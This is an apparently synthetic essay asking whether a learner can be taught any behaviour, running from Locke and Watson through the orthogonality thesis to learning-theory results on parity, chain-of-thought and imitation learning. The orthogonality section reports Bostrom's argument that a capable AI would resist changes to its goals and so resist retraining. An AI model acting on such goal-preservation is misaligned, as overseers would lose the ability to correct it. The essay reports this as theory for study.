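# Whether an intelligence that learns from observation can be taught any behaviour

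## The claim and its four versions

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long claimed, in various forms, that a mind that learns from experience will adopt any behaviour, and perhaps any values, if a teacher controls what it experiences. John Locke compared the mind to white paper in 1690, and in 1924 the American psychologist John B. Watson offered to turn any healthy baby into any kind of specialist. The claim matters now mostly because developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely by choosing what the systems learn from. If it is true, a machine will behave well if it is given the right lessons. Otherwise, some behaviour can't be taught, or the lessons teach something other than what the teacher intended.

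The claim combines three separate questions: whether a learner can acquire a behaviour at all, whether it can do so from what a teacher can show, and whether it will use the behaviour in situations nobody showed it. The answers can differ, for example, when someone learns to drive by watching.

### Learning to drive by watching

Suppose a teenager spends a year of car journeys watching a parent drive. The teenager is the *learner*, which means any animal or machine whose behaviour changes with what it observes. By the end of the year, the teenager should have a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, such as braking or signalling, for every situation. Each journey is a *demonstration*, a record of a teacher performing the behaviour.

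Researchers use the name *imitation learning* for any method that trains a learner from demonstrations. The simplest such method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the whole business as prediction. Write down each situation $s_i$ that the parent met and the action $a_i$ that the parent took, and then pick the policy $\pi$ that disagrees with the record least often:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\pi(s_i) \neq a_i]$$

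The term in the sum is 1 when the policy's action differs from the parent's and 0 when they match. The formula doesn't include the parent's reason for braking. The method also requires knowing which actions the parent took. A child in the back seat sees the car slow down but can't see the pedals, so the child has to guess what the parent did. This harder task is called *learning from observation alone*.

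*Reinforcement learning* uses no demonstrations. The teenager drives and tries things, and the parent responds with praise or alarm. Actions that earn reward become more likely. The parent has to recognise good driving but doesn't have to know how to drive well.

Now suppose the parent stopped at every red light, and each time another car was already waiting there. "Stop when the light is red" and "stop behind stationary cars" both fit the record, so behaviour cloning gives both rules a perfect score. The learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it settle on one of them. A teenager's bias comes partly from years of knowing what traffic lights are for, and a program's comes from its design and the procedure that adjusts it. *Generalisation* is what the learner does in situations absent from its training, such as a red light on an empty road at night. The parent could have ruled out the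 second rule by stopping at such a light once, but would have had to think of it beforehand.

### From white paper to the child machine

The blank mind is an old image, and the writers famous for it mostly claimed less than people remember. In the *Essay concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke compares the mind to white paper and argues that all its ideas come from experience, through either sensation or reflection on the mind's own operations. On this view, a child who saw only black and white until adulthood would have no idea of scarlet. The theory concerns the materials of thought, and a mind could get all of these from experience yet still be unable or unwilling to use them in some particular way. A teacher can also arrange what a child sees far more easily than what the child notices about its own thinking.

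Another passage of Locke's *Essay* comes closer to the claim. Locke complains that people can drill doctrines into children because "white paper receives any characters", and that opinions that began with a nurse's superstition come to pass for innate truths with time and the neighbours' consent. This implies that children absorb bad doctrine easily, but not that they can absorb every doctrine. Locke's *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693) does describe a gentleman's small son as paper or wax for the educator to mould at will, but in the same paragraph Locke grants that every mind has its peculiarity and that hardly any two children will respond to exactly the same method.

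Claude Adrien Helvétius, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment, left the boldest slogan, *L'éducation peut tout* ("education can do all"). But *On pliability and progress* (Gilead, 2009) shows that he thought education had limits. Helvétius held that only bodily pleasure and pain, whether present, remembered or expected, move people to act. In his view, reason cannot overrule the passions and education cannot alter the underlying drive. Education can steer that drive, for instance by encouraging children to rival one another in serving the public good. Locke had thought that reason could overcome selfish inclinations. Helvétius had more faith in schooling as a tool of reform, but thought human nature less alterable. In modern terms, he held that a teacher can choose a pupil's policy but cannot change the pupil's values, so citing his slogan in support of teaching values gets his view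 backwards.

Watson founded behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour and explained most of it by training. Watson's 1924 book *Behaviorism* contains the famous boast that, given a dozen healthy infants and a specified world to bring them up in, Watson could take any one at random and make it a doctor, an artist or a thief, whatever its talents or the race of its ancestors. People who quote the boast usually leave out the next sentence, which begins "I am going beyond my facts and I admit it". Rakos (2013), in *John B. Watson's 1913 "Behaviorist Manifesto"*, reads the passage as a reply to the American eugenics movement, whose supporters held that heredity decides conduct and wanted government to stop people with supposedly inferior genes from having children. That would explain why Watson included a thief and mentioned race. The psychologist B. F. Skinner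 later called the passage careless, but Rakos disagrees, because Watson kept it in the 1930 edition while cutting other exaggerations. Either way, the passage was part of a political argument and reports no experiment. The boast also assumes complete control of a child's surroundings from infancy, which hardly any teacher has, and covers only the child's eventual occupation.

Watson (1929) describes the mechanism behind the boast in *Behaviorism*, a short debate text that shares its main title with the book. A newborn has a stock of responses that certain stimuli produce without training. A loud noise, for example, produces fear. If the child sees another object at the same moment as it hears the noise, once or a few times, the object alone will produce the fear. Watson held that any object in the universe would serve. On this view, the responses themselves are present at birth, and training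 links them to new stimuli and combines them. It is a separate assumption that all pairings are about equally easy, and the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland later listed it among behaviourism's hidden premises.

Watson, the most confident environmentalist of the period, described a fear that a child could unlearn through gradual exposure but not by watching someone else, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach by showing. An eighteen-month-old has become afraid of a goldfish bowl. Reasoning with the child does nothing, and neither does letting the child watch a fearless four-year-old brother put his hands in the water and catch the fish. Uncovering the bowl at the far end of a long table at mealtimes, and bringing it a little closer each day, does work. Watson gives no count of children and no comparison group, so this is an illustration more than a finding.

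Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, applied the idea to machines in the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. But he expected the first child programs to be poor, so the proposal allowed the experimenter to change the learner as well as the teaching. The experimenter would try to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another, a process Turing compared to evolution. He also noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given.

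### Orthogonality: any goal, some agent

The closest idea to this claim in AI theory is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very capable machine might therefore have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom was arguing against the idea that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself what is worth doing.

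This is a statement about which agents are possible. A footnote in Bostrom's paper adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal may still be hard in practice, even for engineers who already know how to build the intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a long reference article, says that at least one agent with a given goal exists somewhere in the whole space of designs, though not necessarily within every architecture or under every way of building agents. One of its arguments is that the space is enormous. If a description of a mind takes a million bits, there are $2^{1,000,000}$ candidates, and a statement that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. The article acknowledges that this argument would work for almost any property, so it is a good argument that such an agent exists but doesn't help someone who has a particular machine to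 train.

Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong says orthogonality is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to manage, and claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

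The argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker that no real computer could run. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it is given, and any measurable goal can supply one. In the thought experiment, AIXI has to design and train a smaller agent that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. If AIXI can succeed, such an agent is possible, even though AIXI itself could never be built.

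Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm can have G. This would imply that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design such an algorithm, that no evolutionary pressure could produce one, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G. Armstrong considers these extraordinarily strong claims.

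The item about reinforcement learning is that if no agent with goal G can exist, then no training will produce one. This is easy to misread as a claim of teachability, that if such an agent can exist, some training will produce it. That doesn't follow, because engineers might write a program with goal G by hand while every system they trained ended up with some other goal, and the thesis would still be true. Even if a suitable pattern of rewards does exist for each goal, each goal might need a different kind of learner. A pattern of rewards also differs from a demonstration, because it doesn't show the learner the behaviour.

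Armstrong gets closer to teaching when discussing machines of roughly human ability. Their makers could start from some human goal, make it malleable, and push it to extremes by reinforcement, such as by rewarding a saintly machine for ever more saintly behaviour. Or they could build a machine in which one part threatens another, as a gunman threatens a hostage, until the threatened part adopts the gunman's aims. Armstrong supports that last step by citing Stockholm syndrome, the attachment some hostages form to their captors. These are sketches of how training might go, and Armstrong assumes the malleability. For superintelligent machines, Armstrong separates two opposing views. One is that they would all converge on a few goals, and the other is that we could not build machines with goals from some large categories. Armstrong grants that the arguments apply less strongly to the second view,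 which is the only one a critic of teachability needs.

Armstrong also declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. This hardly matters for whether such agents can exist, but it is central to whether they can be taught, because teaching changes a learner over time. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that goals can change so freely. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so a capable agent has a reason to prevent changes to them. In Arbital's illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he would then kill people. Bostrom lists several exceptions, including an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. Still, the general tendency means that an agent could be possible for every goal, yet each agent, once clever enough, could resist being taught a new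 one.

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the same boundary. The orthogonality thesis has no bearing on how hard a goal is to instil. Any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, which is inductive bias applied to goals. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts modern AI systems in small steps to reduce their errors, favours complicated and unintended preferences. Only evidence about training can show whether they are right.

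### Four versions of the claim

The history and the theory leave four separate claims that people make in nearly the same words.

1. *The possible-learner version:* for each behaviour, some possible learner could acquire it.
2. *The given-learner version:* a particular learner, already built or born, could acquire each behaviour from some experience.
3. *The real-teacher version:* that learner could acquire each behaviour from what an actual teacher can show it.
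4. *The carry-over version:* having acquired a behaviour, the learner will show it in new situations and hold the value behind it.

"Acquiring" a behaviour here means performing it in situations like those of the lessons; only the carry-over version concerns other kinds of situations. Let $L(e)$ be the policy that learner $L$ has after experience $e$, and let $b$ be the desired behaviour. In the possible-learner version, for every $b$ there are some $L$ and some $e$ for which $L(e)$ matches $b$. The given-learner version fixes $L$ in advance, so only $e$ may change with $b$. The real-teacher version also requires $e$ to come from a limited set $T$, the lessons that the teacher can produce.

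The possible-learner version is nearly true by construction. A car could be built to stand still until a bell rings and to drive in figures of eight from then on. It would acquire a behaviour from experience, and a similar car could be built for any other behaviour that a machine can carry out. But the behaviour comes from the design, and the bell only triggers it. Orthogonality is a claim about which agents can exist, so it supports teachability no more than this example does. Turing's plan is harder because it requires a child machine that can learn a great deal, but it also lets the experimenter choose the learner.

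Once the learner is fixed, its limits matter. A driver who cannot tell red from green will never learn to obey a single lamp that changes colour, however many journeys the parent makes. Watson's boast is an example of the given-learner version, since it concerns any healthy infant, raised in whatever surroundings the trainer chooses. Experiments can confirm this version for one behaviour at a time, but it is hard to refute by experiment, because however many lessons fail, an untried one might work. Showing that *no* experience would work requires a proof about the learner, or at least a good understanding of how it is built.

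The real-teacher version is the one that matters to parents and engineers. A careful parent who never skids never shows a learner how to recover from a skid, even though there are experiences that would teach it. Other lessons are too dangerous or too slow to give, or depend on something the teacher does without knowing how. This version is also much easier to test, because a researcher can fix the learner and the lessons and observe what the learner does.

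The carry-over version has two halves. The first is about behaviour in new situations, such as when a teenager who has only ever stopped behind other cars reaches a red light on an empty road. The second is about values. A teenager who stops at every light, everywhere and at all hours, might do so out of care for pedestrians or fear of a fine. Both motives produce the same driving until the cameras are switched off, and whether any amount of observation could tell them apart is a separate mathematical question.

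## Mathematical results on what a learner can represent and find

Neural networks, the learners behind most modern AI, can represent almost any behaviour. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve or threshold. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single layer of units between input and output matches the function to within that margin across the whole range. Mathematicians call such results *universal approximation theorems*.

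The reason is easy to see when the inputs are yes/no facts, such as 30 facts describing a driver's situation. A network can have one unit for each situation in which the driver should brake. Each unit switches on only in its own situation, and the network brakes whenever any unit is on. A network built this way can reproduce any braking rule, including absurd ones.

But this network is only a lookup table. Thirty yes/no facts can combine into about a billion situations, so the network may need hundreds of millions of units, and whoever sets the weights must already know the right answer in every situation. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but a learner has to find them from examples. The learner can fail because too many rules fit the examples. Even if only the right rule fits, finding it could take too long.

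### What the examples leave open

Suppose a simpler driver considers only three facts: whether the light is red, whether a car is standing ahead, and whether it is dark. These combine into 8 situations. A rule assigns "brake" or "drive on" to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. If the parent has shown the learner what to do in 5 of these situations, $2^3 = 8$ rules still match what the parent did, one for each way of filling in the 3 unseen situations. In each unseen situation, 4 of these rules give "brake" and 4 give "drive on".

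A learner that guesses "brake" in all three unseen situations gets three right under one of the surviving rules, two right under three of them, one right under another three and none right under the last. That makes 12 correct answers out of 24, the same as tossing a coin would average. Any other way of guessing gives the same total. David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem*, published in 1996, gives the general result that, averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally badly on cases it has not seen.

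So a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise. Locke's white paper, taken literally, could record the five situations but would have no basis for answering in the sixth. A learner with a bias does better than chance under some rules and worse under others, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. Every learner that can generalise therefore finds some lessons easier than others.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this matters little in practice, because the average weights all rules equally and almost all rules have no pattern. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs are shorter than $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of $n$ bits has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Nearly all the problems people care about are among these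 exceptions. A learner that prefers short programs can do well on them at the expense of patternless rules, which nobody wants to teach. On this account, neural networks have a bias that suits real problems.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes learning hopeless, but it does not help the parent who only ever stopped at red lights behind other cars. The intended rule and the mistaken one are both short, so a preference for short rules barely favours one over the other.

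### How many examples are enough

If the learner considers only a finite set of rules, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is enough for it to learn reliably. This result belongs to *probably approximately correct* learning. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this framework in 1984, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. The teacher's rule is one of $H$ possible rules. The learner sees situations drawn independently at random from a fixed source, each with the teacher's answer, and picks any rule that fits them all. That rule should err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future situations from the same source. The learner may miss this target with probability at most $\delta$, since it might get unlucky examples.

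Call a rule bad if it errs more often than $\varepsilon$. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits $m$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $H$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

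$$m \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose each rule has a description 1,000 bits long, so the number of possible rules is $H = 2^{1000}$. For 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, and the formula gives $(693.1 + 4.6)/0.01$, or about 69,800 examples. Doubling the description length would square the number of rules but only roughly double the number of examples. Servedio points out that a moderate number of examples is enough even when the rules include every function that circuits of moderate size can compute. This is encouraging for the claim, because the number of examples needed to single out a behaviour depends on the length of its description, not on the number of alternatives.

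An arbitrary rule on 30 yes/no inputs has no short description, because it gives a separate answer for each of $2^{30}$ situations, about 1.07 billion. A learner can only guess in situations it hasn't seen, and will get about half of those wrong. If all situations are equally likely, it must have seen 98% of them, about 1.05 billion, to be 99% accurate. Seeing that many at one new situation per second, without a break, would take 33 years.

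The calculation also assumes that the learner will be used in situations that come from the same source as its lessons. Servedio's example is an animal that learns which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest. Researchers call this difference between training and use *distribution shift*, and the formula gives no guarantee when it occurs. A learner that acts can cause the shift, because its mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never met.

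### Parity, or why finding the rule can be hard

The formula also applies only if the learner can find a rule that fits the examples. Sometimes this is easy. Suppose a parent pulls out into traffic only when certain conditions hold, chosen from 20 yes/no facts. A rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are $3^{20}$ possible rules, about 3.5 billion. About 2,660 examples are enough by the formula. The learner starts by assuming that every fact must be both true and false, which makes 40 conditions. Every time the parent pulls out, the learner crosses off the conditions that did not hold. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits all the examples, so the learner doesn't have to check billions of rules one by one.

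*Parity* is the standard example of a rule that some learners find easily and others hardly ever find. For example, a panel has 100 lamps, some of which belong to a hidden group, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of lamps in the group are lit. There are $2^{100}$ possible groups, and by the formula about 7,400 random examples are enough.

Algebra is a quick way to find the group. With three lamps, let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be 1 for lamps in the group and 0 for the others. Suppose lighting lamps 1 and 2 gives "yes", so $s_1 + s_2$ is odd, and lighting lamps 2 and 3 also gives "yes", so $s_2 + s_3$ is odd. If lighting lamp 2 alone gives "no", then $s_2 = 0$, so $s_1$ and $s_3$ are both 1, and lamps 1 and 3 form the group. With 100 lamps, the same method means solving a larger system of linear equations, which a computer does almost instantly.

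Now suppose the learner can't look at individual examples and can only ask for averages, such as how often the answer is "yes" when lamp 7 is lit, which it receives with a small error. Computer scientists call such questions *statistical queries*. On random panels, a candidate group that differs from the hidden group by a single lamp is right exactly half the time, and so is one that shares no lamps with the hidden group. The learner therefore can't tell from the averages whether it is getting closer. As Servedio explains, Michael Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parity.

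*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) compares how many examples and how many statistical queries are needed to identify a hidden group of $k$ lamps among $n$. About $k \log n$ examples contain enough information, but a learner limited to statistical queries needs on the order of $n^k$ queries. For 10 lamps among 100, there are about 17 trillion possible groups. Forty-four yes/no answers are enough to distinguish them all, but the number of statistical queries needed grows in proportion to the number of groups.

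This matters for AI because gradient descent mostly adjusts a network's weights according to averages over many examples. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parity in reasonable time if it takes the examples in small enough batches and starts from a specially built network that contains no information about the hidden group. The limit therefore depends on the batch size and the starting network.

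Kearns's result also has a loophole. It implies that every learner of this kind will fail on some group, but a designer could build one particular group into the learner. The result therefore doesn't explain why ordinary networks struggle even with the most obvious parity, the one over all the lamps. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with a little added noise cannot teach a network with one hidden layer any parity above a minimal size, even one fixed in advance. Yet such a network can easily represent parity. One hundred units can detect "at least 1 lamp lit", "at least 2 lit" and so on, and alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives the answer.

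### Showing the intermediate steps

A teacher can make parity easy to learn by showing the working as well as the answer. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studied learners that, like language models, predict each token (a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. The simplest is a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by adding up weighted inputs and picks the one with the highest score. A linear predictor can't compute even the parity of two lamps in one step, but Malach proved that, given the right training text, it can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently.

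The proof breaks the computation into small steps. Any efficient computation can run on a circuit of threshold units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. The training text gives the output of every unit in order, ending with the answer. Each token is a simple linear function of earlier ones, and linear functions are easy to learn from examples. In use, the predictor generates the steps itself and uses each one as input to the next. For parity, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of lamps.

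The teacher can also skip steps, but this leaves the learner with a harder search. If each step covers the parity of up to $k$ items, working out $n$ lamps takes about $n/k$ steps. But for learners based on statistical queries, the work needed to learn each step grows exponentially with $k$.

Malach also tried this on multiplication, training a fairly simple network with 775 million weights on products of four-digit numbers with the full working written out. The network got 96.9% of 1,000 new products exactly right. GPT-4, a much larger language model, had scored 5.3% in an earlier study. The comparison supports the theory only loosely, because GPT-4 had no special training on this task and the small network had about 100 million worked examples. The test also used only four-digit numbers, so it shows generalisation to new pairs of numbers but doesn't cover longer ones.

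Later work makes the advantage of showing steps more precise. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the reasoning if the teacher shows all the steps, but that growth is often unavoidable if the teacher shows only final answers. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that dependence on length can also be avoided for learners that must answer as they go along, when the teacher shows all the steps.

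*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It derives a good guarantee for parity over all inputs when the training includes steps, and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The result explains the benefit of the steps better than the difficulty without them, because a weak guarantee doesn't prove failure.

If some of the answers in the parity problem are wrong at random, the algebraic method no longer works, and the best known method takes time that grows almost exponentially. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives an efficient method for this noisy problem when the learner also sees intermediate steps, even if the steps contain errors and come from several teachers who work in different ways.

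Showing only some of the steps can also help. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a chain of parity problems, each involving three bits. If the teacher reveals one of the three, the learner has to find only the other two. A learner based on statistical queries needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples to find a group of $k$ bits among $d$, so with 1,000 bits this hint reduces the requirement from about a million examples to about a thousand.

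All of these results need a teacher that can supply the steps. In Malach's proof, the training text comes from a machine that already computes the function and records its steps. Malach acknowledges that such records may be expensive or impossible to get. A parent can recite the steps of long multiplication but can't write down the steps they use to recognise a hesitant pedestrian. With a real teacher, the claim is therefore harder to satisfy for skills that people have but can't explain.

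### Cryptographic limits on learning

Cryptographers deliberately design functions that are hard to learn. A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Encryption software relies on these functions.

Valiant noticed that no efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions from inputs and outputs, and Servedio sets out the argument. If some learner could, we could give it examples from an unknown function and check its predictions on new inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictions will be mostly right. If its outputs are coin tosses, they will be right about half the time, as in the no-free-lunch example. The learner would then be an efficient test for telling the two apart, and by definition no such test exists. The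 argument still works if the learner can choose which inputs to ask about.

With a 128-bit key there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and by the formula above about 9,300 examples contain enough information to identify one that is 99% accurate. But trying every key would mean checking more than $10^{38}$ keys.

Michael Kearns and Valiant found that public-key encryption also limits learning. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can collect as many examples of correct decryption as they like by encrypting messages themselves. If decryption could be learned efficiently from such examples, the eavesdropper could read private messages. Efficient learners therefore cannot learn every rule in any set rich enough to include decryption, provided that the encryption is secure. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning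 Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) uses cryptographic assumptions to extend a limit of this kind to single network units whose output rises and falls in waves, which are much simpler functions. Earlier proofs had ruled out only gradient methods and similar learners, while this one covers every efficient algorithm.

These limits apply to a learner that sees only inputs and outputs. Anyone with the key can easily compute a pseudorandom function, so Malach's theorem covers it too. A teacher could teach the function by writing out every step of the computation, but this would reveal the key.

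### What the proofs assume

Universal approximation, the no-free-lunch theorem, the sample formula and Malach's theorem are proved unconditionally. Kearns's limit on statistical queries and Shoshani and Shamir's result on fixed parities are too. The limits from pseudorandom functions and public-key encryption depend on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. Learning parity with random errors is widely believed to be hard, but this has not been proved.

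Servedio explains why limits on *all* efficient learners need some such assumption. A computer can quickly check whether a rule fits the examples. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, it could also quickly find a rule that fits. So proving without assumptions that some efficiently computable behaviour is beyond every efficient learner would also prove that P and NP differ. Whether they differ was still an open question in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow expects that they do but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

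Some published limits on learning relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the faster algorithms. Servedio's survey, written before the refutation, includes a few limits on learning decision trees and similar rules that relied on the hypothesis or a closely related one. Those limits have lost their support, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The results described above don't depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithms are still far too slow to undermine the cryptographic assumptions by themselves.

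### Worst cases and the behaviours people want

Proofs can settle the possible-learner and given-learner versions of the claim for a precisely defined kind of learner, and the answer depends on the kind of learner. Malach's theorem shows that the given-learner version is true of linear next-token predictors, since for every efficiently computable behaviour there is some training text that will teach it. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem gives a counterexample to that version for networks with one hidden layer, trained by noisy gradient descent on inputs and their answers.

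What a learner can find also depends on how its examples are chosen. Most of the limits concern random examples, but the given-learner version allows any experience, including lessons chosen by a teacher. Suppose the teacher of the 100-lamp parity shows only panels with a single lamp lit, using each lamp equally often. If lamp 7 belongs to the group, one panel in a hundred has it lit with the answer "yes"; if it doesn't, none do. Even a learner that sees only averages can then find the group, as long as it already knows that the rule is a parity. A teacher who knew a secret key could also encode it in the choice of examples, but only for a learner that already knew the code.

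Most of these limits also concern the hardest rules in a set, such as rules for decrypting messages, which nobody wants to teach a child or a machine by example. Fortnow observes that P and NP could differ while neural networks still work well on the problems people care about. No theorem can show whether honesty is easy to learn, like the rule for pulling out into traffic, or hard, like parity, until someone defines honesty precisely enough to say which set of rules it belongs to.

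## Mathematical results on learning from demonstrations

The guarantee on the number of examples fails when a learner's own actions change the situations it meets, as a driver's do. A teenager who drifts towards the kerb is in a position the parent never took, and so has seen no example of what to do there. This makes another mistake more likely, and that mistake may take the car even further from anything the parent demonstrated. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

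### How small errors grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a journey has $T$ steps and the teacher follows a policy $\pi^*$. The learner trains only on situations from the teacher's journeys and learns a policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be its error rate on those journeys, the chance that its action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the $T$ steps. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete failure, and $J$ is the expected total loss.

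Start the learner and the teacher in the same place, with the same traffic. They stay together until their actions first differ, so up to that point the learner meets only situations from the teacher's journeys. The chance that they ever separate is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$. If they do separate, the lessons guarantee nothing about the rest of the journey, which could cost up to $T$ more than the teacher's. Multiplying the two gives

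$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If a learner has an error rate of 1% over 100 steps and its errors are independent, the chance of a journey with no mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one if each mistake affected only a single step. The bound is higher still, at $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which means failure at every step. This can happen because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the journey. A learner that matches the parent perfectly at 99 steps but always takes the wrong turning at the first has an error rate of 1%, yet spends every journey on the wrong road.

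Mistakes do less harm in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which each answer in a sequence depends on the one before, as when keeping track of whether a count is odd or even. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip cancels it. With a 1% chance of a slip on each answer, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 wrong answers in a sequence of 100. The number of wrong answers still grows with the square of the sequence's length as long as slips are rare.

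### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects lessons in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the record by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task. For each situation it reaches, the teacher gives the action that they would have taken there.
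3. The learner adds these situations and answers to the record and trains again on all of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for many rounds, and the policy that does best in a test is the result.

In the car, this means the teenager drives while the parent calls out what to do. The parent now has to give advice when the car has drifted towards the kerb, which never happens when the parent drives.

To see what this achieves, let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the learner's own situations. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Compare a journey that the teacher drives throughout with one in which the learner drives the first step, then one in which it drives the first two, and so on. Each journey differs from the previous one in who drives a single step. That change adds at most $u$ times the chance that the learner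 gets the step wrong. Adding up all $T$ changes gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If the teacher can always correct a mistake within five steps, $u$ is at most 5. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound on total cost is then 5 instead of 100, and it grows only in proportion to $T$. But on a mountain road with no barrier, one wrong action can ruin all the remaining steps, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

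The error rate in this formula also has to be small, which requires a single policy to fit the teacher's answers in all the situations that successive versions of the learner reached. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy that fits these answers nearly as well as the best policy does, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

DAgger helps with the real-teacher version of the claim by expanding what the teacher can show. But the teacher must stay available throughout training and answer questions about situations they would have avoided, and someone must let the learner make mistakes. A library of recorded journeys meets none of these requirements.

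### Counting journeys instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that recorded demonstrations are often not fundamentally worse than a teacher who answers questions, contrary to the usual view for over a decade. They studied behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which developers also use to train language models. The learner gives each possible action a probability, and its penalty is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the action the teacher took. The penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and rises to about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

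Suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the teacher's policy is among the $H$ policies the learner considers. After $n$ complete demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2H/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, and each policy has a description of 1,000 bits, about 56,000 journeys are enough to bring the learner within ten percentage points of the parent's arrival rate, with 99% confidence. This is true whether a journey takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than $T^2$.

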